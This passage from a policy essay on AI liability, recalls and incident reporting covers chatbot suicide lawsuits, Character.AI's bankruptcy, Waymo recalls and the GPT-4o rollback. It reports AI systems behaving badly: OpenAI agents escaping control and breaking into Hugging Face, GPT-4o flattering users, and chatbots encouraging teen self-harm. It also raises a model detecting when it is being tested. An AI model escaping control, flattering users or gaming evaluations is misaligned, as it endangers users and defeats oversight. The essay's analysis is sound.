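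A maker can still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has abolished this defence. Developers of new models will probably invoke it often. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company looked for.

### The missing directive

The new rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They also cover damage to property that is not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that are not used for work at all. Only individuals can claim. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves, so a qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects cannot get compensation under the directive.

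A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

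The rejected applicant now depends on national liability law and on EU equality law. Equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, but she has no general right to the data that would reveal those facts.

### The deaths of young chatbot users

The most important American claims so far concern chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his long, intimate conversations with the app's characters, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

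In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, she declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

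No jury heard the case. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms that are not public. The settlement came just under two years after Sewell's death and fifteen months after his mother sued, which is fairly quick for a case of this kind. It meant that no appeal court would decide whether a chatbot is a product, so Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

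The claim may have changed the product before it produced a payment. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, and it came twenty months after Sewell died.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they had better evidence than most claimants. They alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody had intervened. If so, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had violated its terms of use, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that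 he had been at risk long before he used it. Those arguments concern causation, which is likely to be the hardest element to prove in any suicide case.

In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. At least eight states were also suing the company over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

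### Collecting the money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million. Disney made the opening bid of $20 million in the company's auction (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). If that were all the money available and every creditor ranked equally, each would get at most 40 cents on the dollar. But secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, and other assets may add to the total.

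Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the app without taking on the company's debts to injured users. The court scheduled the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December. The early filings did not address what would happen to the lawsuits against the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

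Lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing costs. This makes the case a more worrying precedent, since many AI start-ups lose money, and a family may win against a company that has already spent all its money on computing. Garcia also sued Google, which could certainly pay. A long supply chain makes it hard to assign blame, but it can also give claimants a solvent defendant.

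### When a state brings the claim

A public authority can sue over AI harm without waiting for an injured person to do so. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI said that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

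California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta relies on, allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at only $1,250 per violation. Bonta's deception claim may therefore cost OpenAI far more than his claim about the agents.

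If the figure of 80 is right, it also illustrates how legal claims can inform the public, apart from any money they recover. The public learned of the undisclosed incidents because an official with the power to demand answers was preparing a case.

### Orders before the harm happens

Courts can also act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The Unfair Competition Law allows an injunction against a company that only "proposes" to break the rules. Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models.

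Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself, building artificial general intelligence, and deploying systems that can hack other people's computers or escape their developers' control. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The case may depend on this claim, because a private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition by spending staff time to counter an unlawful practice.

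The groups must then show that the companies are breaking the law. Some of the five practices look much easier to challenge than others, because hacking is already illegal but no statute forbids building a very intelligent machine.

If the nonprofits want an order before trial, a California state judge will weigh how likely they are to win and whether they would suffer more without the order than the companies would suffer under it. A strong showing on one point can partly make up for a weaker one on the other. Federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires a likelihood of success, a likelihood of irreparable harm, a balance of hardships in the claimant's favour, and an order that serves the public interest. California's test helps the nonprofits because no damages could repair the harm they fear. They also quote the defendants' own executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who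 has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, and a judge would need evidence about these companies' next models.

But a freeze on frontier models would impose losses on the companies and on everyone who would have benefited from the models. The nonprofits may have to cover some of those losses. In California, a private party that wins an order before trial must post security to cover the defendant's losses, up to a limit the judge sets, in case the order turns out to be wrong. This is close to Calabresi and Melamed's rule 4, under which whoever stops a useful activity compensates those who were carrying it out. For a freeze, realistic security could be billions of dollars, which no consumer group has. Public authorities don't have to post security.

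Florida made a narrower request. It had already sued OpenAI, and on 28 September its attorney general asked a state court to bar the company from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. But according to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The break-in had also given OpenAI reasons to pause, so the motion may not have caused the pause.

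A judge could use an injunction to stop development, as a regulator with a veto could, but development continues unless the claimant persuades the judge to stop it. Florida's request is more likely to be granted than the nonprofits', because a judge can more easily order a company to accept outside checks than an industry to stop.

### Harm too large to pay for

An injunction can prevent harm only if somebody foresees the danger. If nobody does, and an AI system causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, its developer will be unable to pay the judgments against it and most victims will go unpaid. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give victims a second source of money and might make developers more careful.

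Whether insurance makes a company more careful depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions. The AI company with $100 million in assets would not spend $5 million to cut its chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. With full insurance at a fair price, its premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. If the insurer can check, it would offer the lower price, and the company would buy the precaution to save $8 million. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same price either way. The company then saves nothing on its premium by taking the precaution and has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

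Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the first effect outweighs the second. Insurers can, for example, inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, refuse to cover it, leave it to pay part of each loss, or fund safety research. They can help least with small risks and with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because customers already avoid dangerous products. They can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where market pressure does little to make companies careful and founders tend to be overconfident.

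Insurers won't necessarily use these tools. They have sometimes priced risks too low to win business, or rewarded paperwork instead of safety. Trout therefore opposes an insurance requirement for every kind of AI harm and favours one limited to catastrophic losses at a few leading developers. Ideally, they would buy this cover from a single specialised insurer that they own jointly, so that each has money at stake in the others' safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would still carry the risk itself.

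This account of when insurance works is persuasive, although Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject. A jointly owned monopoly could also hinder new competitors. Any insurer can pay only a limited amount. American nuclear plants share a scheme that covers about $16 billion per accident, which is large for an insurance pool but small compared with the damage from the disasters that worry AI researchers.

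The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around that limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he would have courts make defendants pay punitive damages for the risk in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to catastrophe.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that does minor damage. If a court awarded $1 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, the developer would expect to pay the same $10 million and would take the catastrophe into account. The developer would need $1 billion to pay such an award, so Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. He would also apply strict liability to the riskiest AI development.

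The award depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the judge put it at 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and at 1 in a million it would be $100 million. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages are likely to be constitutional, though in 1993 it upheld an award of 526 times those damages, partly because of the harm the defendant could have caused.

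Weil's proposal also assumes that a developer can avoid damages for near misses only by making its systems safer. But a developer could also hide near misses, and with $1 billion at stake it would have a strong incentive to do so. The proposal would therefore need a strict duty to report incidents, with penalties for not reporting that are larger than the damages a company could avoid.

### Should liability be the main tool?

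The best argument for relying on liability is that nobody has to predict how an AI system will fail. Character.AI could legally offer its product as entertainment without a regulator approving it or listing romantic conversations with teenagers as a hazard. Garcia could still sue, under legal principles much older than chatbots. Liability also lets developers, who know their systems best, decide which precautions to take, and it lets useful systems reach people without waiting for official approval.

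Liability can still produce false refusals. Yao warns that if courts have no clear method for dividing blame, developers may face costs so unpredictable that they hold back useful products or move to more lenient jurisdictions. When Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors, it also shut out an unknown number of teenagers who enjoyed them safely or found them comforting.

The other side has a more serious objection, which is that a claim can't begin until someone has been injured, and money does little for a dead child's parents. Liability also works best in the cases that are easiest to see, with one victim, a record of what happened and a defendant that can pay. The rejected job applicants may have only the last of these. There is still very little evidence that liability makes AI safer, only a few confidential settlements and some product changes that companies made while regulators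 were also pressing them.

Better rules of evidence, like those in the new directive, would help people with serious injuries more cheaply than a new licensing agency could. They would do much less about small harms spread across many people, where public authorities have to bring the claims, and almost nothing about a disaster whose damages exceed any developer's assets. To cover such disasters, a legislature that rejects control before deployment would have to make insurance compulsory and then trust insurers to do much of what a regulator would have done.

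## Recall and withdrawal: stopping a system already in use

Damages pay for past harm but leave the dangerous product in use. Recalls are meant to get it repaired or removed before it hurts more people. The best records of how well recalls work come from cars, and in 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis became the most important AI case so far.

### From first complaint to repair

In the United States, a car recall often begins with drivers' complaints, for example about failing brakes. The maker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then investigates. If either concludes that the car has a safety defect, the maker must report it, write to the owners within 60 days and offer a free repair, as NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains. For about five years, the maker must then tell the agency how many cars it has fixed.

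Few complaints lead to a formal investigation. NHTSA received 75,267 complaints in 2019 and opened 88 investigations, according to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Manufacturers often agree to a recall before the agency opens an investigation, so the low number is less alarming than it looks.

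NHTSA is slow to finish the investigations it opens. The inspector general sampled 27 from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617. Engineering analyses, the more detailed stage, had averaged 1,001 days against a goal of 365. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open, so the final averages must be higher. Staff blamed their workload and manufacturers' requests for more time, among other things.

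The time between a maker learning of a fault and recalling the product is harder to establish. *The Recall Decision Exposed* describes a data set that records this delay for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018. NHTSA did not have this information in a form it could analyse. In the worst cases the delay lasts years. General Motors engineers knew by 2004 that some ignition switches could slip out of position and cut the engine, which also disabled the airbags. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

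Makers start most recalls without official pressure. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 997 recalls in 2025 and classes 123 of them as influenced by the agency. Those 123 covered half of the 31 million vehicles and pieces of equipment recalled. This may be because makers are more reluctant to start large recalls, or because the agency concentrates on faults that affect many cars.

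### How many products get fixed

After a recall is announced, owners still have to take the car to a garage or send the toaster back. The vehicle figures below come from NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which handles most household goods, presented its figures at a 2017 workshop, and *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the overall rate. WHIO-TV reported the last figure, from the charity Kids In Danger.

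| Recalled products | Share repaired, returned or otherwise corrected |
|---|---|
| US vehicles, recalls from 2012 to 2022 | 65.8% |
| US vehicles up to three years old | about 87% |
| Consumer products, including stock in warehouses and shops | 65% |
| Consumer products already in people's homes | about 6% |
| Children's products recalled in 2022 | 22% |

The figure of about 65% for consumer products is high mainly because companies can easily pull unsold stock, so it isn't directly comparable to the other figure of about 65%. The 6% figure understates how many people are safe after a recall. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) points out that people may throw away a cheap product, which makes them safe but doesn't count as a correction. The 22% figure is based on few records, since only 34 of the 96 requests behind Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality Report* (2024) produced enough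 data.

Car recalls do better because owners register their cars, so the manufacturer has their addresses. But one manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not be getting its recall letters. Owners move or sell the car, and US law lets dealers sell a used car, but not a new one, with an unrepaired recall fault.

Repair rates also drop when the remedy is delayed, from about 80% of cars if the maker has it ready within 60 days to about 50% if it takes a year. Part of the gap may have other causes, because the slow recalls include the Takata airbag campaigns, which covered many old cars. Makers had a final remedy within 60 days for 79% of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

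A maker that refuses to cooperate can delay a recall much longer. Between 2010 and 2019, the CPSC tried to force a recall through a formal case only six times. Most of these took more than a year and one took almost seven, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The product can stay on sale throughout unless a court stops it. The agency therefore prefers to negotiate, which gives an uncooperative company some bargaining power.

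### Self-certification and type approval

American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, but it tests some models afterwards and relies on recalls to deal with faults that emerge. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, normally after tests by an approved technical service. European authorities can also order recalls, so the EU has a veto before sale as well as the remedy used in the US.

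Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, estimated front-seat occupants' risk of serious injury or death once a crash has happened. They built one statistical model from crashes of American-regulated cars and another from crashes of European-regulated cars, then applied both to the same sets of crashes.

| Type of crash | Where the crashes happened | Risk in US-regulated cars | Risk in EU-regulated cars |
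|---|---|---|---|
| Front or side | United States | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front or side | EU | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover | United States | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover | EU | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars seem to protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. But the estimates are so uncertain that the 95% interval for each of the four comparisons includes no difference.

Even a precise result would be weak evidence about approval before sale, because the standards themselves differ. *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025), from the road safety campaign group ETSC, notes that EU rules, unlike American ones, require the front of a car to be less dangerous to pedestrians. ETSC also reports that road deaths had fallen by 16% in the EU and risen by 25% in the United States since 2013. It attributes part of the American increase to larger, heavier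 vehicles. Buyers' tastes and consumer crash ratings also affect safety, as Flannagan's team acknowledges.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of approval before sale. Doing so would require comparing cars built to the same standard, some approved by an authority and some certified by their makers, and counting both defects and crash injuries.

Approval before sale can also fail completely. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities approved the cars, as did the US Environmental Protection Agency, since American law requires approval for emissions, though not for safety. Researchers noticed the problem in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. A regulator that tests AI models faces the same difficulty if a model can detect when it is being tested.

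### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In April and May 2026, some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports, and temporarily restricted freeway driving.

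Waymo later resumed freeway rides, and a similar problem occurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. They did so three more times on 9 November. The next day a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The following week Waymo said it had stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, its second such pause of the year. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

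The DMV acted two days after the incidents on 9 November, whereas NHTSA's preliminary evaluations took more than a year and a half on average. One reason is that California in effect keeps part of its veto after the cars are on the road. A company needs a state permit to run driverless cars there, and the DMV can restrict or suspend that permit immediately if it sees a danger. NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can order a recall, and the maker can contest the order in court.

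How quickly a regulator can stop a system still depends on honest information from the company. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, saying the company had not at first shown it the video of the dragging.

Waymo's general safety record complicates the case for stopping its cars. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If that is right, grounding the whole fleet over closed lanes would prevent 18 injury crashes in Waymo's cars for every 100 it caused by returning people to ordinary cars, which would be a serious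 false refusal.

But the 82% is an average, and it doesn't show that the cars are safe near road works. Waymo only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so most of those miles were on city streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents, but that is weak evidence of safety when people are working on foot in those lanes. The DMV's decision seems reasonable because it was narrow. Waymo's taxis still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and many passengers who would have taken the freeway can still get a slower driverless ride.

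### What a remote update solves

Waymo's other November recall went much more smoothly. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

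Ordinary recalls miss some cars because the manufacturer can't find the owner or the owner doesn't bring the car in for repair. Waymo avoids both problems because it owns its cars and can update them remotely. It can update all 4,488 cars, while an ordinary recall of that size would leave about 1,500 unrepaired at the average completion rate.

However, a completion rate of 100% shows only that every car has the new software, not that the software works. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after many incidents of cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo had sent out an update late in 2025 to fix this, but most of the violations came afterwards. Anyone can see that a new brake hose isn't cracked, but to find out whether an update makes a car stop for school buses, the company has to test it in many situations and then keep monitoring it in traffic.

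Updates also can't help until somebody knows what to change. Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes at the end of November, so it kept its cars off freeways. That is a good temporary measure for a taxi because the company can mark every freeway on a map. It is harder to restrict part of what a chatbot does. A company can tell its chatbot not to give medical advice, but a user's question about how many of her tablets are safe with wine may not look like a request for medical advice.

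### Rolling back a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can therefore replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and could encourage users' anger or impulsive decisions.

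OpenAI described the update and its withdrawal in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Removal was complete roughly four days after the release.

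The company had also missed a chance to stop the update before release. It had no specific test for flattery, but some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

The fault in this case was unusually easy to detect, because flattery is obvious and many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users posted examples online. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at advising older people about medicines, few users would have noticed, and OpenAI might have rolled it back months later or not at all. No regulator took part, so OpenAI alone decided whether the fault was bad enough to act on.

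A rollback also brings back whatever was wrong with the earlier version. Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, died two weeks before this update, and their claim concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update. Switching off a model would avoid this problem, but people may depend on the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend or a working method they relied on. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

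Withdrawing a model can disrupt an organisation that relies on it. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' records and has moved the staff who used to do this to other jobs. If the developer withdraws the model overnight, doctors may have to work without summaries until the hospital has tested a substitute. This disruption is the cost of undoing in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's analysis, and it grows as the hospital relies on the system for more of its work. The hospital can reduce it by keeping a second model ready, or enough trained staff to cope for a few weeks.

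### Orders to destroy a model

US regulators have sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

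Deleting the data alone would have let the companies keep most of what they had gained, because a trained model works without the pictures it was trained on. But these orders punish companies for how they obtained their data, so they don't help someone harmed by a faulty model trained on lawful data.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a recall for bad performance. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused some of them. The company had to stop using such systems for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them, and tell outside firms that had received either to do the same.

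Such an order would be much harder to apply to a large general-purpose model. If 1% of a company's training data had been obtained unlawfully, nobody could simply cut out the corresponding part of the model. The company might have to train a replacement from scratch, at a cost far greater than the harm done by the violation, while its customers lost the original. A judge might reasonably prefer damages in that case.

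### Weights that people have already copied

An order to delete or withdraw a model works only on people the authorities can find. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the official copy and offer a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it.

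In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For a hosted model, this could end access across the EU. For a model with published weights, it could remove the model from the provider's website and discourage large companies from using it, but it would not remove copies already downloaded, such as one on a student's laptop.

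How much an incomplete recall matters depends on the fault. Suppose people have downloaded a model 10,000 times and a recall gets 99% of them to delete it, far more than car recalls usually achieve. If the model gives wrong doses for a heart medicine by mistake, the recall has removed most of the danger, because 100 copies will mislead far fewer patients than 10,000. If the model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the recall has achieved much less, because the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete it, and anyone who keeps a copy can make thousands more.

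The release is effectively irreversible for that second kind of danger. By Ottaviani and Wickelgren's reasoning, a regulator might therefore be right to approve an AI model as a hosted service but refuse the same model as a download.

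## What AI incident records say about the two designs

A good record of past failures would help a government decide how much to rely on each design. More review before release would make sense if most harm came from faults that a test could have found, while spending more on remedies would make sense if most came from later changes or misuse. Two large public collections of AI failures exist, but both depend on what journalists chose to report, so neither can show which causes account for most of the harm.

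### Who collects incidents, and what counts

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, TIME, 2026). Anyone can submit an article about a harm or near miss involving an AI system. Editors group articles about the same event under one incident number, and these numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

The editors also search for cases themselves, which affects what the database contains. At least 15 of the 148 incidents they added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked election videos prompted a search of the local press for older cases. Kosovo's share is high because of that search, not because the country is unusually dangerous. Some of the 109 incidents in Atherton's previous batch came from similar searches of Balkan news sources.

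The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection that software compiles from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. The models label an event an incident if AI led to injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or damaged property, communities or the environment. They label it a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to such harm.

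That second category is very broad. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The hazards included a speech by the United Nations human rights chief and a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. The promise seems to be listed twice, under different titles but with the same date. A day or two later, the OECD's total had fallen to about 17,048.

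### Cause, timing and intent

Several research groups have classified the entries in the AI Incident Database. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that might happen. It covered 214 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) was published. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses language models instead of people to classify incidents, so it has covered many more, and the database publishes its results for 988 incidents.

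| | Most common answer | Second | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The AI system: 699 (71%) | People: 281 (28%) | 8 (1%) |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1%) |

The 97% is not a strong argument for remedies, because the coding shows when the harm arose, not when somebody could have discovered the fault. A biased hiring tool that rejects its first applicant in March counts as "after deployment", even if a test in January would have revealed the bias. The database also omits successful vetoes, just as recall records omit devices that the FDA kept off the market.

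The figures on intent are more informative, though they depend on who coded the incidents. In an earlier set of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, coders classified 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. The share of intentional incidents has since grown, rising every year from 2021 to 2025 according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

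Neither design works well against a criminal who fakes a daughter's voice to extort money from her father. The criminal does not ask a regulator for permission and is hard to find afterwards. Any effective control would have to apply to the company that makes the voice generator, either by requiring safeguards before release or by making the company pay when it omits them.

The MIT project also sorts incidents by the EU AI Act's risk levels. On its MIT AI Risk Repository page, 5% involve systems that the Act would prohibit and 26% involve high-risk systems, the category that the Act requires to be assessed before sale. More than two-thirds would therefore fall outside that category. If these figures are roughly right, the Act's main form of prior control applies to a minority of the failures that the press reports.

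It may be wrong, because the language models did worst on this part of the coding. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) compared how two experts and eight models each classified the same 10 incidents, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the two experts was 0.56 on the Act's risk levels and 0.31 on how severe the harm was. Four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final verdict on risk levels less often than chance would predict. Better instructions brought the best model up to the experts' standard, but the researchers had written those instructions using the same 10 incidents. Every model did at least as well as the experts on cause, timing and intent, so the table above is more reliable.

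### Why a count is not a rate

To compare the danger of two systems, a researcher needs to know how often each one does harm when people use it:

harms per use = reported harms ÷ (share of harms reported × number of uses)

The databases supply only the number of reported harms. Suppose the press reports 40 harms from a chatbot that people use a billion times a year, and 4 from a hospital program with a million uses. The chatbot has ten times as many reports, but the hospital program has 100 times as many per use. Now suppose the press reports one in ten of the hospital program's harms and one in a thousand of the chatbot's. Then the two cause harm at the same rate per use.

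Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. Booth notes that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But ChatGPT only launched in November 2022, so the use of such systems probably grew much faster than reports did, and the risk per use may have fallen. The OECD says incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but that share also depends on how much other AI news is published. The OECD also warns that its software, which collects articles for four days after an event, will probably count later articles as separate events.

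Most harm never becomes news. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that is 630,000 people a week. Atherton's list for May to July contains 11 incidents about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers. Many of the 630,000 would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm it caused. But if ChatGPT worsened the condition of even one in a thousand of them, the database would be missing hundreds of cases a week.

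Hilbert concludes that every report of AI harm is "a floor rather than a measurement". That is fair for harm as a whole, but the OECD's total is not a reliable floor because it also counts speeches.

A better way to get a failure rate is to test a system deliberately and count the failures. Hilbert cites a review of 151 such audits, which found that about 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. "Potentially harmful" is a broad category, but an audit at least records how many recommendations the auditors examined.

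### Duties to report

A law can make companies report their own failures instead of waiting for a journalist. Three laws would do this for some AI systems.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | Little practical effect before the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
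| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, with revenue above $500 million a year | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The EU duty covers the widest range of harm. It applies to deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

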